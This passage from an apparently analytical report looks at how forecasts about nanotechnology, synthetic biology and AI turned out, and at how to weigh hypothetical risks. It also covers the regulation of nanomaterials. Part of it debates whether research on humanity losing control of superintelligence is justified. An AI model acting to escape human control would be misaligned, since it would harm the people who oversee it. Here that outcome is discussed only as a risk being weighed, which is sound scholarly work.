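The best-known market forecast for nanotechnology came from a 2001 US National Science Foundation report that Roco co-edited. An early version predicted that nanotechnology would affect $1 trillion of products within 10 to 15 years. Roco now describes it as a forecast for products that depend on nanotechnology to be competitive, and says worldwide revenue passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. He puts the figure for 2020 at about $3 trillion, including $750 billion in the United States.

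These totals come from industry surveys and from experts' estimates of how much of each industry's output depends on nanotechnology. They include the full price of the first device or system that contains a nanoscale component, because the component's own value is hard to separate out. For example, revenue from chips with features under 100 nanometres rose from nothing in 2000 to about $350 billion in 2020, most of the semiconductor industry's revenue. A large amount of ordinary chip business began to count as nanotechnology when features shrank below 100 nanometres. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades and would almost certainly have passed that threshold without a federal nanotechnology programme.

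The news site Nanowerk criticized this way of counting in *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, published while the forecasts were still growing. In an example it takes from the consulting firm Cientifica, a $100 dose of a drug contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, but the forecast counts all $100, a thousand times the nanomaterial's value. Counting this way, the firm Lux Research expected sales of about $1.5 trillion in 2010, of which only $3.6 billion, or about a quarter of one percent, was for the nanomaterials themselves.

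Forecasts for the same year could therefore differ enormously. Cientifica predicted $2.95 trillion for 2015 with semiconductors and $1.5 trillion without them. A 2010 report that counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices predicted $26 billion, less than one hundredth of Cientifica's larger figure, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010). The National Academy of Sciences committee could not verify how Lux had reached an earlier forecast of $2.6 trillion by 2014. Lux's own figure for 2004 sales was much lower, at $158 billion, and 92 percent of that came from established materials and processes, some of which manufacturers had used for decades.

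In 2023 the National Nanotechnology Initiative commissioned a narrower estimate of actual sales from the Parnin Group, a Virginia consultancy, which identified nanotechnology companies and added up their revenues. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) reports that the study put the American total for 2022 at $67 billion to $83 billion, or $268 billion to $297 billion with microelectronics and semiconductors included. The lower range is about a tenth of Roco's American figure for 2020, even though the programme paid for the study and had an incentive to find a large number. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out big companies in industries such as drugs and oil refining, where nanotechnology is only part of the business.

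The Parnin study covered only the United States, to which Roco assigns about a quarter of global revenue. If that share is right, the study's range implies worldwide sales of roughly $270 billion to $330 billion in 2022 without chips, and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion with them. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on what is counted. On Roco's definition, it came true two years early. With Parnin's companies plus chips, the market reached a trillion dollars by about 2022, several years late. With Parnin's companies alone, it was still less than a third of the way there in 2022.

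Roco derived the companion forecast of 2 million nanotechnology workers by 2015 from the $1 trillion revenue forecast, assuming one worker for every $500,000 of revenue, so it isn't separate evidence. The US Economic Census instead asked companies directly. Kiley (2022), in *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy*, reports that in 2017 about 3,700 firms with 171,000 employees described nanotechnology research and development as their main business. Roco's method had already given 568,000 American workers for 2013. The census figure is too low as a count of everyone in the field, because a company can choose only one category.

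Harper, Cientifica's founder, has since turned against large market forecasts. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, he says that they helped people get access to ministers and investors but didn't help a company work out whom to sell to. He adds that his firm's 2003 report had already called the idea of a single nanotechnology market close to meaningless. Cientifica published its $2.95 trillion forecast for that market a few years later.

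### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists often predicted correctly what they could make but not whether it would sell. Fuel is the clearest example. The Californian company Amyris engineered yeast to turn sugar into farnesene, an oil that refiners can convert into diesel, but the fuel was too expensive to attract drivers. Amyris had told investors to expect 40 to 50 million litres of farnesene in 2012. It withdrew the forecast that February, moved into ingredients for cosmetics and fragrances, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. ExxonMobil announced in 2009 that it might spend $600 million on fuel from algae. In 2018 it aimed to be technically able to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025, but by early 2023 it had stopped funding the work.

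A project to make the malaria drug artemisinin with engineered yeast came much closer to success. Manufacturers extract the drug from sweet wormwood, and the project's supporters wanted a cheaper and steadier supply. In 2004 the Gates Foundation granted the project $42.6 million to build on work in Jay Keasling's laboratory at Berkeley. By 2013 the yeast was making 25 grams of a precursor per litre, and the drug company Sanofi was turning the precursor into artemisinin at a factory in Italy, with plans to produce 50 to 60 tonnes a year.

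Sanofi's plant made no semi-synthetic artemisinin in 2015. Farmers had grown so much wormwood that the natural product sold for less than $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi needed $350 to $400 to break even. Sanofi sold the plant in 2016. The scientists had met an ambitious technical goal within a decade, but their product could not compete with the farmers' on price.

Forecasts that laboratories would make viruses from published genetic sequences came true quickly. A team in New York State made poliovirus this way in 2002, and biosecurity specialists then warned that larger viruses would follow. In 2017 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox. Forecasts of harm have not come true so far, as no one is known to have used a virus made this way as a weapon. But these were skilled teams in well-equipped laboratories, and much of the fear was about what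 would happen when other people could do the same.

The physicist Freeman Dyson made an optimistic version of that forecast in 2007. He expected genetic engineering to become a household hobby within fifty years, with kits for gardeners and games for children. Biosecurity analysts worried that this would happen sooner and that some hobbyists would intend harm. More recently, they have worried that AI could supply the skills that untrained people lack.

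Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could search the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how biologists produce a virus from a known sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

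The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

The result is much stronger evidence about how hard the work is than about how much AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25. Because so few people finished, the trial's 95 percent confidence interval for that multiple is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes the forecast. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

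There were signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, against 55 percent in the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Participants with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the team devised after seeing the results, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it is also consistent with a slight reduction. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions.

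So the forecast that untrained people would soon do advanced biology was wrong for the summer of 2025. Whether it is still wrong in December 2026 is less certain, because models have improved a great deal since then. The organisers also made the task easier than a real attempt by providing the laboratory and materials, but harder by allowing only eight weeks and no study outside the sessions.

### AI

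People forecasting AI's abilities have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating how fast they would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

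| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
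| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven.

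The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd's 7 percent was for the end of 2027, a much earlier deadline, so the higher figure doesn't show that the experts forecast better. If they thought success equally likely each year, 60 percent over fifteen years is only about 6 percent a year, and they too would have been very surprised by what happened in 2026.

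Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster trend did last. He also treated progress on benchmarks as adding a fixed number of points each year. At low scores, progress is closer to multiplying the score, so a system that has gone from 2 percent to 4 percent may later go from 10 percent to 20 percent, rather than to 12.

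Forecasters do better over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Language models had also improved faster than most experts expected in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

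Some forecasts were slightly too fast. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months usually took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, was also a little ahead of events, which have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly. Even so, it forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

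Todd has a stake in the results too, because he has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. But he publishes his misses, and anyone can check the scores. He also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

### Which way the errors point

Forecasters expected assemblers too early and AI too late, so no standard correction, such as adding ten years, will work. The most likely reason is that AI already had working systems, enormous budgets and a measured rate of progress, which forecasters expected to slow. Assemblers had none of these, and their advocates assumed that the money would come. Virus synthesis fits this explanation because it depended on methods of making DNA that many paying customers wanted improved. With so few technologies to compare, this is only a plausible guess. If it is right,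 forecasters should check whether a technology has a funded trend and, if it does, rely on that trend more than feels comfortable.

Forecasts of what follows a successful demonstration tend to be too high. A company that uses yeast to make a drug still has to compete with farmers, and a novice with good instructions may struggle to keep cells alive. Forecasts of AI revenue are an exception, probably because a company can deliver software to millions of customers without building a plant for each new product. Adjusting forecasts downward therefore makes most sense for uses that involve physical work, factories or learning a manual skill.

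Market forecasts also tend to be too high, though a broad enough definition of the market can make them look correct. Forecasts of public reaction tended to predict too much alarm because people assumed the next controversy would resemble the last one. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology interested the public much less than genetically modified food did, but this is little reason to expect calm over AI. Nerlich already saw high awareness of AI in 2018, along with strong hopes and fears.

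We can't apply one general correction to forecasts of harm. The nanotube warning did well because it concerned a particular shape of fibre, which toxicologists could test in mice without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Nobody can test grey goo that way, and Rees's bet shows that even a million casualties may not settle an argument about their cause. We can't tell from the record whether people have worried too much or too little about dangers of this kind.

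## Deciding how much concern a hypothetical risk deserves

We can't judge from past forecasts how much to worry about a danger with no precedent, but somebody still has to decide how much time and money to spend on it. In the 2000s, some philosophers who studied nanotechnology argued that most imagined dangers deserve very little of either. Critics now make much the same argument against research on the risks of superintelligence.

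### Nordmann's argument against speculative ethics

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, set out the argument at a time when ethicists were debating immortality, machines that read thoughts, and the economics of unlimited manufacturing. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Writers on future technology often start from "if this were possible" and end by treating it as coming, with no evidence in between.
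2. Ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on one problem is lost to another.
3. Imagined futures draw attention away from technologies that already affect people.

He concludes that ethicists should start from present capabilities and problems, and from the promises people are making now. He also argues that nobody can coherently imagine a radically improved human being, but that objection applies only to human enhancement.

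His clearest example of the slide from "if" to "then" concerns ageing. We can reasonably say that if medicine could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will stop ageing is complicit in murder today. That conclusion depends on whether such a treatment is possible, but the shortened version omits this condition. If the chance of such a treatment is one in a hundred, the chance that anyone will ever have to decide about withholding it is at most one in a hundred.

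Extrapolation can hide missing evidence. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which severely paralysed patients use to spell out words. The rate had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the draft projected something close to the speed of natural speech by 2020, with no discussion of whether the growth would last. The projected date was too early, but in 2023 two research teams in California reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words per minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann's objection still holds, because a forecast made without good evidence can come close to the truth by luck.

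Nordmann accepts far-fetched thought experiments about the future as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also approves of how people approached global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, Nordmann supported an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility.

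### Did imagined futures displace present problems?

To support his claim about displacement, Nordmann noted that ethicists were discussing mind-reading machines while surgeons were already implanting electrodes that stimulated the brain to relieve tremors and depression. These electrodes could also change a patient's mood.

Two years later, *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) extended the complaint to the whole field. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books, and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip judged most of the work too futuristic. For example, few ethicists had studied remote monitoring of patients, although it was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals. They also noticed that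 ethicists make a technology sound more powerful by debating its consequences, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for an ethical debate.

Nordmann and Rip were making an informed judgement. They did not count the speculative papers or show that the people who wrote them would otherwise have studied remote monitoring. A philosopher who enjoys puzzles about mind-reading may not start studying hospital procedures when told to give up those puzzles.

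Other fields give mixed evidence. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones mostly side with Nordmann. They point to stem-cell research, where the argument over the moral status of embryos left little attention for informed consent or the exploitation of women. This suggests that attention is limited, but laboratories were already destroying embryos, so in this case one present problem crowded out others.

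Their account of the Human Genome Project supports the opposite conclusion. The project spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, speculated that doctors would be using patients' genes to choose preventive drugs by 2010, which was far too early. King and colleagues still credit the early ethical work with helping people write suitable guidelines and laws. Preparation can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong, at least if the technology is already on its way.

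### Three replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, ethicists should consider unlikely outcomes because some would be extremely harmful or beneficial, and people can't avoid or pursue them until someone works out which are which. Roache can accept that attention is scarce and still deny that current or likely problems always have the first claim on it. If a child is trapped in a cave, for example, we send rescuers even when they will probably fail, because the child's life is worth so much.

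King and colleagues respond by imagining several children in different caves and too few rescuers. The rescuers should then go first to the caves where they are most likely to succeed. That is right if each cave holds one child. But suppose one cave holds a hundred children, with a 2 percent chance of saving them all, and another holds one child, with a 50 percent chance of rescue. On average, rescuers would save two children at the first cave and half a child at the second. Roache is right that we can't rank problems by likelihood alone.

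The harder problem for Roache is that people can imagine endless unlikely catastrophes. She mentions a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues answer that if we banned everything with a non-zero chance of disaster, we would have to ban ordinary chemistry, since a new compound might destroy the ozone layer. They call Roache's case "only partially successful", which seems fair. She grants that some possibilities are too unlikely to bother with, but her argument gives no way to decide which ones. It also doesn't justify the slide from "if" to "then", because a terrible outcome needs evidence for its probability just as a mild one does.

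The German philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology if people examine what they know about it, and he classes the result as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. In an exploratory study of thought-reading machines, philosophers might ask what we value about privacy without suggesting that anyone needs a new law. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation about computing on similar grounds, as a way to notice values and raise questions that people would otherwise miss.

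Exploratory philosophy is a good answer to the complaint about "if" and "then", because it continues to treat the risk as hypothetical. It does not answer the complaint about scarce time, since it takes up hours that could go to applied ethics. And if exploratory work gives no practical advice, it won't help a funder decide whether to act.

In 2014 Nordmann extended his criticism to anticipatory governance, the approach that Guston and others had developed for nanotechnology. He argued that governing technology doesn't require trying to know the future, and that trying could make people less able to see what was already happening. Defenders of the approach replied that they weren't trying to know the future. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) distinguishes four activities: predicting what will happen, planning towards a chosen goal, exploring several plausible futures,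 and examining the visions of the future that people already hold. Nordmann's criticism applies mainly to prediction, which the defenders had already rejected. A group that compares several conflicting futures is also less likely to treat one of them as settled.

So Urueña shows that people can discuss the future without sliding from "if" to "then". But Nordmann had never objected to most of these exercises. In 2007 he recommended examining present visions, and in 2014 he spoke well of some uses of scenarios, so much of the dispute is about what the word "anticipation" means. Urueña concedes that planning and exploring can still distract people from the present, and notes that researchers have often assessed poorly what participants learn. A funder also can't learn from these exercises how much a particular danger deserves, because that requires some idea of how likely it is.

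### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows where Nordmann and Roache really disagree. All the numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real technology.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a technology arrives and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe that kills a billion people. Early work would cut the risk of catastrophe by one hundredth. The expected number of lives saved is:

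0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 50,000

This is an average over many imagined cases. In 99.5 percent of them, no catastrophe would have happened anyway, so the work would save nobody.

The result changes a great deal if the technology is less likely to arrive, or if people could wait for clearer signs of it and still get most of the benefit:

| Chance of arrival | Benefit still available after waiting | Expected lives saved by acting now instead of waiting |
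|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 50,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 5,000 |
| 0.05% | None | 500 |
| 0.05% | 90% | 50 |

If the same money could save 10,000 people from an existing disease, early work on the hypothetical danger is the better choice only in the top row. Roache is right that work with a 95 percent chance of being irrelevant can still be the best use of money, though it often won't be, as Nordmann argues.

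The calculation also shows how much the slide from "if" to "then" can inflate an estimate. A writer who forgets the "if" in effect sets the chance of arrival at 100 percent and gets a million expected lives, which is 20 times too high if the real chance is 5 percent and 2,000 times too high if it is 0.05 percent.

How much people lose by waiting depends on the kind of work. Toxicologists lose little, because they can't test a material until somebody has made some. Negotiators who need ten years to agree on a treaty could achieve almost nothing if they wait and then get only two years' warning. Waiting also avoids all the work of preparing if the technology never arrives.

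The one-hundredth reduction is perhaps the hardest number to estimate, and it could be negative. Nordmann and Rip worried that ethical debate makes a technology seem more credible. If publicity from the early work attracted enough investment to raise the chance that the technology arrives from 5 percent to 5.05 percent, the added danger would cancel almost all of the benefit.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

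Nobody could give a meaningful probability for many of the dangers that people associated with nanotechnology. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines arguments that we should not develop a technology merely because it could lead to something terrible. Such arguments are sometimes sound. For example, nobody should put a newly made pistol to their head and pull the trigger, even with no reason to think it is loaded. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action could conceivably start a war.

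Hansson proposes two tests. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, for example, but they might also gather intelligence that helps prevent a war. The second is to ask whether the harm would be just as plausible without the technology. Almost any useful new technology could divide people who have access to it from people who don't, so the "nano divide" that some critics feared is a poor reason to single out nanotechnology.

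These tests remove weak arguments before anyone multiplies a danger's probability by its harm. They can't show that a danger that passes is likely enough to deserve funding, so someone still has to estimate its probability, at least roughly.

Loss of control over superintelligence passes the second test, because it can't happen unless somebody builds superintelligence. The first test is harder to pass, since superintelligence might also cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. Those benefits weaken the case for never building it, but not the case for research on how to build it safely, which wouldn't require giving them up.

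### The charge against AI risk research

In 2006, Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann, who used human-level AI as one of his examples in 2007, replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously. He compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

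Nordmann's logic was right. Anyone could have written the same sentence about molecular assemblers. But his choice of example looks worse now that AI agents do some research tasks unaided and AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize recent research on similar grounds, citing Nordmann. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for papers on AI and existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparably permanent disasters. They found 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three read each paper and noted how it defined AI, how it justified dates and probabilities, and which economic and political conditions it considered.

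Bareis and colleagues found that authors often moved from AI to superintelligence without explaining how one would lead to the other. Many gave dates or probabilities that were more precise than the evidence allowed, and one argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers should prioritise. They would rather see attention go to the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. They also criticise a failed Californian bill for its concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

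The review is good evidence that many of these papers argue badly, but much weaker evidence that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues accept that their databases don't cover every view, and they cite an earlier observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Some of their criticism concerns papers that link loss of control to machines becoming conscious. That criticism doesn't apply here because this report defines superintelligence by performance, and a system could outperform people at almost every intellectual task whether or not it was conscious.

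An obvious reply is that capable AI systems now exist. Bareis and colleagues ran their search two years before OpenAI announced its automated research intern, so the papers they reviewed could not have drawn on such systems. This partly addresses Nordmann's complaint about "if" and "then", because the argument no longer starts from a hypothetical capability.

But the argument for worrying about superintelligence has three "ifs". AI has to keep improving until it greatly exceeds people, people have to lose control of it, and the result has to be catastrophic. Today's research agents are evidence mainly for the first, and even there they don't show that AI can sustain its own improvement. In the illustrative calculation, this evidence would raise the 5 percent chance of arrival but have much less bearing on the 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who argues directly from "AI agents can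 do research" to "we are about to lose control" is still sliding from "if" to "then", only at a later step.

The reply also weakens the complaint about displacement. In 2007, ethicists had to choose between studying existing brain implants and hypothetical mind-reading machines. A researcher who tests whether today's AI agents obey their instructions is working on a present problem, and the results may also be relevant to future systems. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* doubted the prospects of nanoethics partly because bioethics began only after the things it studied had long existed. Some research on AI risk now has existing systems to study, but other work, such as planning how to share the wealth that superintelligence might create, does not.

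Attention is still scarce now that capable systems exist, and competition for it may grow because these systems cause present harms that also need attention. A legislature that spends a month on extinction risk can't spend the same month on policing. To justify spending it on extinction risk, someone has to show that the work would reduce the danger and that waiting would be harmful.

The case against waiting is stronger than it was in 2007. Researchers had no capable general system to experiment on then, so postponing many kinds of safety research probably did little harm. They can now run those experiments, and there may not be much time left. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, leaves less time than governments usually need to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

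## Framing the risk so that someone can act on it

Regulators can act only on what their laws cover, so the way people describe a hypothetical danger largely determines who can work on it. In the 2000s, American officials came to treat the main risk of nanotechnology as toxic particles instead of runaway machines. That gave scientists and regulators plenty to work on, but it left nobody responsible for the risk of runaway machines.

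### From runaway machines to toxic particles

Bosso, who studies public policy at Northeastern University, reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology published between 2003 and 2013. He sorted the dangers people discussed by how familiar they were. The least familiar came from writers such as Michael Crichton, whose novel *Prey* describes self-copying nanobots that escape human control. Others were half familiar, such as medical treatments that would disrupt pensions and family life by letting people live well past 100. The most familiar were the problems of any new industrial product, such as workers breathing in something harmful. Bosso argues that policymakers should concentrate on these, because they already know which questions to ask.

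In March 2010, AOL News ran a series claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. The office that coordinates the federal nanotechnology programme replied that the reporter had wrongly assumed nanoparticles were inherently dangerous. It said that annual federal spending on research into health, safety and environmental risks had tripled, from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. The increase was actually about 2.6-fold, and safety research still received only about 5 percent of the programme's spending. The office also wanted people to weigh an "essentially theoretical risk" against new products and jobs. Bosso points out that supporters of synthetic pesticides had used the same argument in 1947, decades before anyone had measured the harm they did.

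Particles were easier to govern than self-copying machines because they already existed. A toxicologist could buy carbon nanotubes and inject them into mice, and a regulator could find the manufacturer and require respirators. With self-copying machines, there was nothing to test, no manufacturer to regulate and no exposed workers to protect. People who feared them could ask for a halt to research, which had little support, or for a study of whether they were possible, which Congress ordered once. Nobody was close to building one, so leaving them out probably did little harm at the time. It would have done more if the field had moved quickly, because agencies focused on particles had no reason to track progress toward such machines.

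Even for particles, the word "nanotechnology" misled researchers. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, by the consultant Hilary Sutcliffe, explains that the usual 100-nanometre cut-off is a very poor guide to whether a material is hazardous. A Greenpeace campaigner told her that his side should have worried less about the "ology" and more about which materials were dangerous, and said, "We probably lost ten years because of this." That is one person's recollection, but it fits the success of the narrow warning about long, stiff nanotubes.

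### The dilemma of uniqueness

Promoters had good reason to call nanotechnology unique, since governments are more willing to pay for a revolution than for better materials science. Bosso describes how this claim trapped anyone trying to govern the technology. If a technology is unlike anything before it, experience with older technologies is no help. Regulators must either wait to see what happens, by which time it may be too late to act, or ban sales until somebody proves the products safe, which only a small group of activists wanted.

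Most of the scholars in Bosso's review eventually looked for similarities between nanomaterials and substances that regulators already knew. If carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres, regulators can treat them the same way. An employer doesn't need to know whether a particle has unique properties before limiting how much of it workers inhale. Bosso thinks a product's use will usually determine how it is regulated. A coating that kills microbes is a pesticide under American law, and a particle that carries medicine into the brain is part of a drug, so each already has an agency responsible for it. He expected people to stop talking about "nano" as a category.

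This is good advice for dangers that resemble earlier ones, but it excludes any others, however serious, because no existing agency will see them as its responsibility. Anyone who reframes a risk to make it governable should therefore write down what the new description omits and find someone else to monitor it, which nobody did systematically for nanotechnology.

### Fear of another GM-food backlash

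Between about 2003 and 2005, many writers on nanotechnology worried about a different danger, a public backlash like the one over genetically modified food. Bosso finds the comparison throughout the early papers. Kristen Kulinowski, a chemist at Rice University, warned her colleagues in 2004 that they ignored public concerns "at their own peril". In this framing, the risk was that an ill-informed public would harm the technology.

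If ignorance had caused the backlash over food, as this description implied, the remedy was for the government to teach people about nanotechnology early. The 2003 Act required public discussion, and federal funds also supported research on public attitudes and a network of museums and other places that taught nanoscale science informally. Some of this was useful in itself. But as early as 2004, one reviewer noticed that a group of Canadian bioethicists seemed more concerned with protecting the new science from a backlash than with any particular law or ethical guideline.

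Some scholars thought the comparison was overdone, and the revolt never happened. By then the fear had affected companies too. Sutcliffe describes businesses putting "nano" on packaging to attract customers, then removing it because they expected a backlash, although public dialogues had found most people fairly supportive. A consultation for the German government found that most of the aversion was among experts and academics. When the European Union began requiring labels on cosmetics containing nanomaterials in 2013, sales apparently did not change.

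Removing the word made regulation harder. In 2008, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was trying to find out which nanomaterials were on the market, one of its two main sources was a list of consumer products advertised as containing them. Each company that dropped the word made such a list less complete. Because companies feared alarming the public, they had a reason to hide information that regulators needed to judge whether alarm was justified.

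### Working through a law from 1976

Describing the risk as toxic particles put much of it under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976 to regulate chemicals. The Act did not fit nanomaterials well. To win industry's support, Congress had let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without systematic testing. Companies could also withhold data from the public by declaring it confidential business information. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, and according to Bosso, the agency then stopped trying to use the Act to take substances off the market.

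The Act's worst misfit was that it did not account for size, the property that defined nanotechnology. It requires a manufacturer to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the agency defines a chemical by its molecular identity. A particle of titanium dioxide 10 nanometres wide therefore counts as the same chemical as ordinary titanium dioxide, which was already on the approved list. Carbon nanotubes do not count as graphite because their atoms are arranged differently, and in October 2008 the EPA told manufacturers that the existing listing for graphite did not cover them.

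Where the Act did apply, it changed what companies did. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005. The agency restricted uses, required protective equipment, limited environmental releases and ordered some companies to run tests. These controls are the clearest success of the particle framing. The agency imposed them without waiting for proof that nanotubes had made anyone ill, and a legal order is fairly direct evidence that a company would otherwise have been free to act differently. But the materials already existed, so this was early regulation of a real product rather than governance of a speculative technology.

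In 2009 Terry Davies, a former EPA official, proposed merging the government's scattered environmental and health agencies into one new department, but the government never did. Bosso calls this pattern path dependence, meaning that decisions made decades ago limit what people can do now because laws, court rulings and habits have grown up around them.

### What companies reported when they had a choice

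The EPA first tried a voluntary program for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which opened in January 2008, had two parts. In the basic part, companies would submit what they already knew about their materials. In the in-depth part, they would help plan and pay for new safety tests. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

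EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results as of December 8, 2008:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations that sent information | 29 |
| Nanoscale materials they described | 123 |
| Companies that agreed to help with new tests | 4 |
| Share of commercial nanomaterials that nobody reported | About 90% |

Most companies described what their materials were made of and how people used them, but very few sent studies of the materials' toxicity or of what happens to them in the environment. The EPA still called the programme successful, partly because it had uncovered several companies that had failed to file required notices for their nanotubes. In the same document, the agency conceded that most companies seemed unwilling to test their materials voluntarily. A similar British scheme had collected 11 submissions in a little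 over two years.

The 90 percent figure is rough because the agency estimated the market from two public databases, which included foreign suppliers and some products whose contents nobody had verified. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) treats the same numbers as proof that the programme failed. The campaign group's reading is more convincing than the agency's, because even a large error in the estimate would not explain why only four companies agreed to help with tests. A company that pays for a test may produce evidence against its own product, a risk its competitors avoid by staying silent. Bosso lists this free-rider problem as a general weakness of soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and voluntary programmes that no court enforces.

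### Mandatory reporting and the 2016 reform

The EPA proposed a compulsory version in April 2015 and published it on January 12, 2017. According to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), it was the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) wrote that the agency had been trying to issue such a rule for over a decade, against opposition at every step from industry and other parts of the government. Opposition continued after publication. The agency moved the starting date to August 14, 2017, and *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017) asked for a delay until six months after the agency had issued guidance.

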